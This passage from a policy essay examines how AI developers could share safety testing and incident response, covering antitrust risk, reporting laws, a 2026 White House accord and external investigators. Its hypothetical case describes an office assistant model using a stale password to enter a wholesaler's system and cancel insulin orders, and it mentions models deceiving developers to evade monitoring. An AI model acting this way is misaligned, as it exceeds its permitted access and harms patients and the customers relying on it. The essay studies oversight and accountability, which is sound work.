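Doctors and nurses had similar fears about admitting mistakes. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects reports that hospitals send to specialised safety organisations. Lawyers generally can't obtain these reports or use them in court, and anyone who improperly reveals one can face a fine.

Patients can still find out what happened to them. If a nurse gives someone ten times the correct dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the medical chart and call the nurse as a witness. The law protects the hospital's separate analysis of why the mistake happened, such as a report that two similar bottles stood on the same shelf. A hospital can't make the chart secret by attaching a copy to its report.

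A version for AI could keep server logs, access records and notices to victims available to the courts, while protecting what an engineer frankly tells a sharing centre about why nobody stopped the test. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but this protects less because a lawyer can still demand documents directly from the developer.

Legislators would have to define carefully which documents stay confidential. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that hospitals couldn't use the 2005 Act to withhold reports that state law already required them to make or keep. Developers could face the same problem if they used one document as both a legally required incident report and a confidential analysis. They should write two separate documents and put the basic facts in the incident report, which a court can see.

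### How to lower the legal risk

Developers don't need to wait for new laws to design a safer arrangement. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that they already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Five features would help:

- A neutral intermediary should receive warnings and remove anything that competitors don't need. It must not become a channel for secrets. Mayer Brown reports that two American appeals courts, in cases about pricing software, asked whether the software pooled competitors' private information.
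- Members should never exchange prices, customer lists, training budgets or launch dates. A lawyer should attend meetings and stop conversations that drift towards them.
- Any developer that meets published conditions should be able to join. The Frontier Model Forum is vulnerable here because, as Just Security points out, it has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members.
- The group should publish its standards, explain them, and let a developer that fails a test appeal to people who don't work for its competitors.
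- Each developer should decide separately on its releases and record its own reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be following some of this advice. They have been negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models through an API, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The agreement would cover only models already on sale, and each side would promise not to keep the other's data. These terms would protect most commercial secrets, but neither company would get to check the other's models for dangers before release.

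The last feature would require changing the earlier example in which engineers from Alder, Birch and Cedar jointly advised each company to delay any release that relied on tests in the faulty sandbox. If all three had followed the advice, a customer could have alleged that they had agreed to hold back products. It would be safer for the contractor or a testing body to say which test results were unreliable and why. Alder could then delay its model without knowing what Birch and Cedar would do. A power to keep a halted test from resuming for 72 hours carries less risk than a joint delay to a release, because customers can still buy everything they could buy before. The developers should still describe this power in a request for a business review letter before anyone uses it.

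## Who answers to the public for a joint body's decisions?

When a developer tests, releases and repairs its own model, the public knows whom to blame if something goes wrong. When several organisations share the work, each can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands". Incident-reporting laws for AI apply to individual developers, not to any joint body they set up, so the developers would have to arrange much of that body's accountability themselves.

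Accountability requires more than knowing who made each decision. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship in which others can also question the decision-maker, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences.

### A missed flaw and a late warning

Suppose that in 2027 the hypothetical developers Alder, Birch and Cedar pay for a common testing body called Linden.

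- 3 February: Linden's test committee, with one engineer from each developer, decides how to check whether models respect their permissions. It limits each run to two hours to save money. Birch's engineer objects.
- 1 March: Linden reports that Cedar's new model behaved well in all 400 runs. The report mentions the time limit.
- 8 March: Cedar releases the model as an office assistant that can work alone for days.
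- 19 March, a Friday: A pharmacy chain leaves the assistant to tidy its stock records over the weekend. After 31 hours it finds an old password, enters a wholesaler's system and cancels orders it takes for duplicates, including orders for insulin.
- 21 March: The wholesaler calls Cedar at 10:00, and Cedar stops the assistant within 20 minutes. Cedar, Linden and the cloud provider Elm form a unified command at 11:00. They argue over the wording of a warning until 19:00, and only then do the pharmacies hear about the missing insulin.
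- 22 March: Three patients who couldn't get insulin go to hospital.

The patients can't tell who was responsible from the facts about each organization's role. Cedar correctly points out that its model passed the common test. Linden correctly replies that it ran the tests its members had agreed on and disclosed the limit. Alder and Birch helped design a test but had no say in the release, and the unified command didn't exist when the assistant cancelled the orders.

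The 400 clean runs were good evidence about short tasks, because a model that misbehaved in 1% of such runs would have had only about a 2% chance of completing all 400 without misbehaving. But they provided no evidence about the 31st hour. The committee had reason to worry about long tasks, because Irregular had reported in 2026 that its incidents usually occurred after hundreds of steps.

It helps to take the decisions one at a time.

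| Decision | Who made it | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the tests to two hours | Linden's committee, over Birch's objection | Why it ignored a known danger of long tasks |
| Sell the model for jobs lasting days | Cedar | Why it relied on two-hour tests |
| Leave an old password where the assistant could find it | The pharmacy chain | Why the password still worked |
| Hold back the warning for eight hours | Cedar, Linden and Elm | Why they didn't send a short, uncertain warning at once |

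Cedar is the most responsible because it knew about the limit and could have run longer tests itself or made the assistant stop after two hours. But its mistake doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. The command's delay, for example, would have been just as bad if the tests had been excellent.

Patients can sue Cedar, and a regulator may be able to fine it. Both have a harder time questioning Linden's committee, which explains its decisions mainly to the three developers whose engineers sit on it.

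### The duties each developer keeps

| Law or proposal | Deadline for telling the authorities | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that such an incident has occurred, with the same 24-hour rule | Signed, and in force from 1 January 2027 |
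| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the Act |
| Australia's proposal of 10 November | "Rapidly", with no number of hours or days | No published bill, thresholds or start date |

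New York's reporting deadline is stricter than California's. It is shorter, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it can start running when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore can't wait until it has finished investigating to report the incident.

Both states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. Cedar's case might count as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, though its lawyers could argue that the assistant was doing the job its customer had given it. If no patient had been hurt, the cancelled orders would almost certainly not have counted, since property damage alone has to exceed $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to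 provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but these penalties don't apply to them. Neither law requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model, although data-breach laws sometimes do.

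Australia's plan could go further. The government intends to require incident reports and independent evaluation of models, and to set up a new regulator that would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman notes that the government hasn't decided whether directors and senior officers could face personal penalties. If they could, a director would have a strong reason to ask what a joint body had been told and when.

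### Can a joint body report for its members?

A joint body could write a report for Cedar, but Cedar would still have to make sure the right authority received it. California and New York both allow one kind of substitute, a federal law, regulation or guidance document that state officials have designated as at least roughly as strict as their own rules. No such designation is publicly known. Linden's private rules wouldn't qualify unless the federal government adopted them first. The bill text published by the New York State Senate also requires a developer using the federal route to send New York a copy at the same time.

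A developer that reports an incident to one public authority may still have to report it to another. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a developer that alerts the police within 24 hours still has to tell the new state office within 72 hours. The EU and Australian schemes also direct reports to public authorities. Linden could help most by offering a common form that meets the strictest requirements. A named officer at Cedar would check, sign and send it.

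Suppose Cedar privately warns Birch about the password problem. Birch doesn't have to report Cedar's incident, because both state laws cover only incidents involving a developer's own models. But if the warning leads Birch to discover that its own model has injured someone, Birch has to report that, whatever it has promised Cedar. Members should include an exception for such reports in their confidentiality agreement, along with a rule that each report leaves out other members' secrets.

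Oddly, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy clause in a testing agreement with CAISI, the federal testing office, might therefore limit what a developer tells California, while the same clause in an agreement with Linden would not.

A joint team may also know something before the developer does. If Elm learns about the patients on Monday and Cedar's lawyers hear on Thursday, New York officials will ask when Cedar itself had the facts. The team should send the developer a timestamped written report of every important finding.

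Reporting to a state doesn't make the facts public. New York, like California, exempts these reports from records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even California's legislators may receive versions with supposed trade secrets removed. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended wider limits on using a developer's voluntary disclosures against it. Such limits would make it easier for Cedar to admit the eight-hour delay, but they shouldn't stop the patients from finding out about it.

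### The White House Accord

The American government's main answer in 2026 was a voluntary text that puts responsibility on each company. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

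1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and should keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

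The text had no dates at first. On 3 December officials met the companies and set some, CNA (2026) reported.

| Deadline | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

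The last promise is the weakest, because a company could keep it by trying and failing to hold the meeting. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

The accord adds oversight inside each company, but the signatories don't share tests, warnings or emergency staff under it. They agree that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that they also have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. They promised to meet regularly to set standards. The Brazilian outlet TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that on 3 December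 they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which neither Nvidia nor xAI belonged to in June.

In the invented case, the accord might have helped with Cedar's part, because an auditor could have asked why Cedar was selling a model for weekend jobs after two-hour tests. But nobody would have been assigned to audit Linden's committee or the unified command.

The auditors are another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the history of accounting partly supports her concern. Large American accounting firms used to review one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte published a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron's accounts. Later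 that year Congress created a separate board to inspect auditors.

### Common rules or separate responsibility?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want some common rules, though they differ over how soon the government should enforce them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called on the American government to set formal safety standards and create a regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat. One legitimate reason to want common rules is that without them, a developer that spends three weeks on extra tests can lose customers to one that doesn't. A less admirable reason is that rules favor large companies, which can afford compliance staff when small ones often can't.

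Mark Zuckerberg, who wants no private or public body in charge, signed the accord and called it "a significant positive step". Signing fits his view because the accord leaves each company to run its own controls. His position helps accountability, since Meta can't blame Linden if it alone tests and releases a model. Separate methods may also catch flaws that a common test would miss. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve.

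Oversight inside each company works less well when the cause of an incident affects several companies. Meta's 2026 incident came from a contractor's fault that also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, and no amount of oversight inside Meta would have warned the other two. The victim of an attack also can't choose which company's internal controls protect it.

Other critics think any voluntary promise is too weak. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call, the November 2026 declaration by governments and companies, lacked force. Its signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 campaign for international "red lines" that no developer may cross, so a declaration without limits was bound to disappoint it. The criticism is fair,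 though governments and companies could hardly have negotiated binding limits as quickly.

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force if a large developer includes it in its published safety framework, because SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties when such a developer breaks its own framework. If Cedar wrote there that it would answer each of Linden's findings before a release, it would risk a penalty by ignoring one. Cedar could delete the promise, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is probably the easiest way to give a joint body's findings legal weight without a new law, but company lawyers may advise against writing anything specific because of the legal risk.

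Smaller developers fear rules written by their largest competitors, a complaint that Aidan Gomez of Cohere has made most sharply. Developers that publish their models' weights can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so a standard that required a working off switch for every copy would in effect ban their business. Still, two developers that publish weights, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, have signed a common text, the Paris Call.

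A joint body could reduce these fears by giving smaller and open-weight developers votes on its test committee and basing members' fees on their revenue. New York's law will similarly charge only large developers for its new office. Open-weight models would still need a different test before release, because the developer can't repair every copy afterwards. Smaller companies would have to accept that a small developer's model can also be dangerous.

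### What can the members do themselves?

The easiest remedy is a written record. For each important decision, Linden and the unified command would note the time, what was decided, who decided it, the evidence they had and who disagreed. In the invented case, the record would have included Birch's objection in February and the eight-hour argument in March. A clerk can write each entry in a minute or two, so it needn't slow the response to an emergency.

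However, keeping a record can make people less candid. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read every remark will be reluctant to guess, and early guesses are valuable in an emergency. It therefore makes sense to log decisions and the reasons for them, but not every sentence of the discussion. Similarly, American air accident investigators use cockpit voice recordings and may publish relevant parts of a transcript, but the law forbids them to release the recordings themselves.

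Members should also publish a report after each serious incident. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. Both will combine incidents and remove names. California's first summary may contain very little, since officials judged that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

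A joint body could be more accountable to the public by publishing its decision log within a month of closing an incident, leaving out passwords and instructions that would help an attacker. This would barely slow its response, because publication comes afterwards. Members would be less candid, though, since they would know that a bad decision would appear under their names. The body could keep near misses anonymous, as aviation does, and name members only when someone outside the group has been harmed.

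Outsiders on the board would help with decisions made before an emergency, such as the two-hour limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the five members of the accounting board that Congress created after Enron, and exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants. A hospital safety expert on Linden's board might have asked what happens when a task lasts all weekend. Outside directors need their own staff and the right to publish a dissent, or the developers can easily outwit them with technical detail.

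Outside directors would slow Linden's planning by a few days, and they shouldn't have to approve emergency actions. Developers may also hold the frank discussion privately before the meeting. If the log shows that decisions were settled before they reached the board, the outside directors should say so publicly.

Whistleblowers can reveal what is missing from the log. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and update them monthly on the investigation. Every quarter, developers must tell their officers and directors about the reports, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing.

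These protections bind frontier developers, so they would probably not cover Linden's own staff, though California's general law protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to officials. The Future of Privacy Forum lists employee protections as a feature of California's law but not New York's. Linden should therefore promise its staff, and any engineers on loan, the same protection in their contracts. The drawbacks of such a channel are that someone has to sort serious reports from office quarrels, and that colleagues may speak less freely if they worry that a half-formed idea will reach the attorney general.

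### Who should investigate from outside?

A joint body shouldn't investigate its own worst failures. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the agency that regulates airlines. It invites the airline and the aircraft maker to help establish the facts, because they know the equipment, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Its own staff write the analysis. The law keeps the board's report on the causes out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies to help.

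The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, but its final report often takes one to two years. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced the model under investigation twice. An investigator of AI incidents would need to publish preliminary facts within days and urgent warnings immediately, but could take several months to determine the causes.

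The United States briefly had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry. The board spent almost eight months investigating a 2023 attack in which hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. Its 2024 report found that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. But the board couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another attack. An AI investigator would be harder to silence if it had its own law, fixed terms for its members and the power to demand records. METR and Redwood Research had none of these when they investigated OpenAI's agents, so they relied on OpenAI's permission.

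Review by a public authority would make a joint body most accountable to the public, because an authority can impose consequences that the body's members might spare one another. The American government has so far preferred voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers can submit certain frontier models for federal review before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order doesn't provide for anyone to review the decisions of a body like Linden.

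If an authority had to approve issuing a joint warning or isolating a server beforehand, agents could do a great deal of damage while officials looked for the right person to sign. It would be better for the unified command to act first and send its log to the authority the next day. The authority could then order changes to the rules and refer serious misconduct for punishment. For standing decisions, such as how long a test should last, officials have time to object before the rule takes effect.

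Candour is harder to protect, because developers will tell an authority less if every admission can lead to a fine. Australia's proposed division between a regulator and a technical institute could help if developers gave their frank analyses to the institute and their mandatory reports to the regulator. The institute would have to pass on evidence of immediate danger, or of a developer hiding harm, and everyone should know this before they speak. Cedar could then explain privately to the institute why its leaders argued for eight hours, but it couldn't hide the length of the argument from the regulator or the patients.
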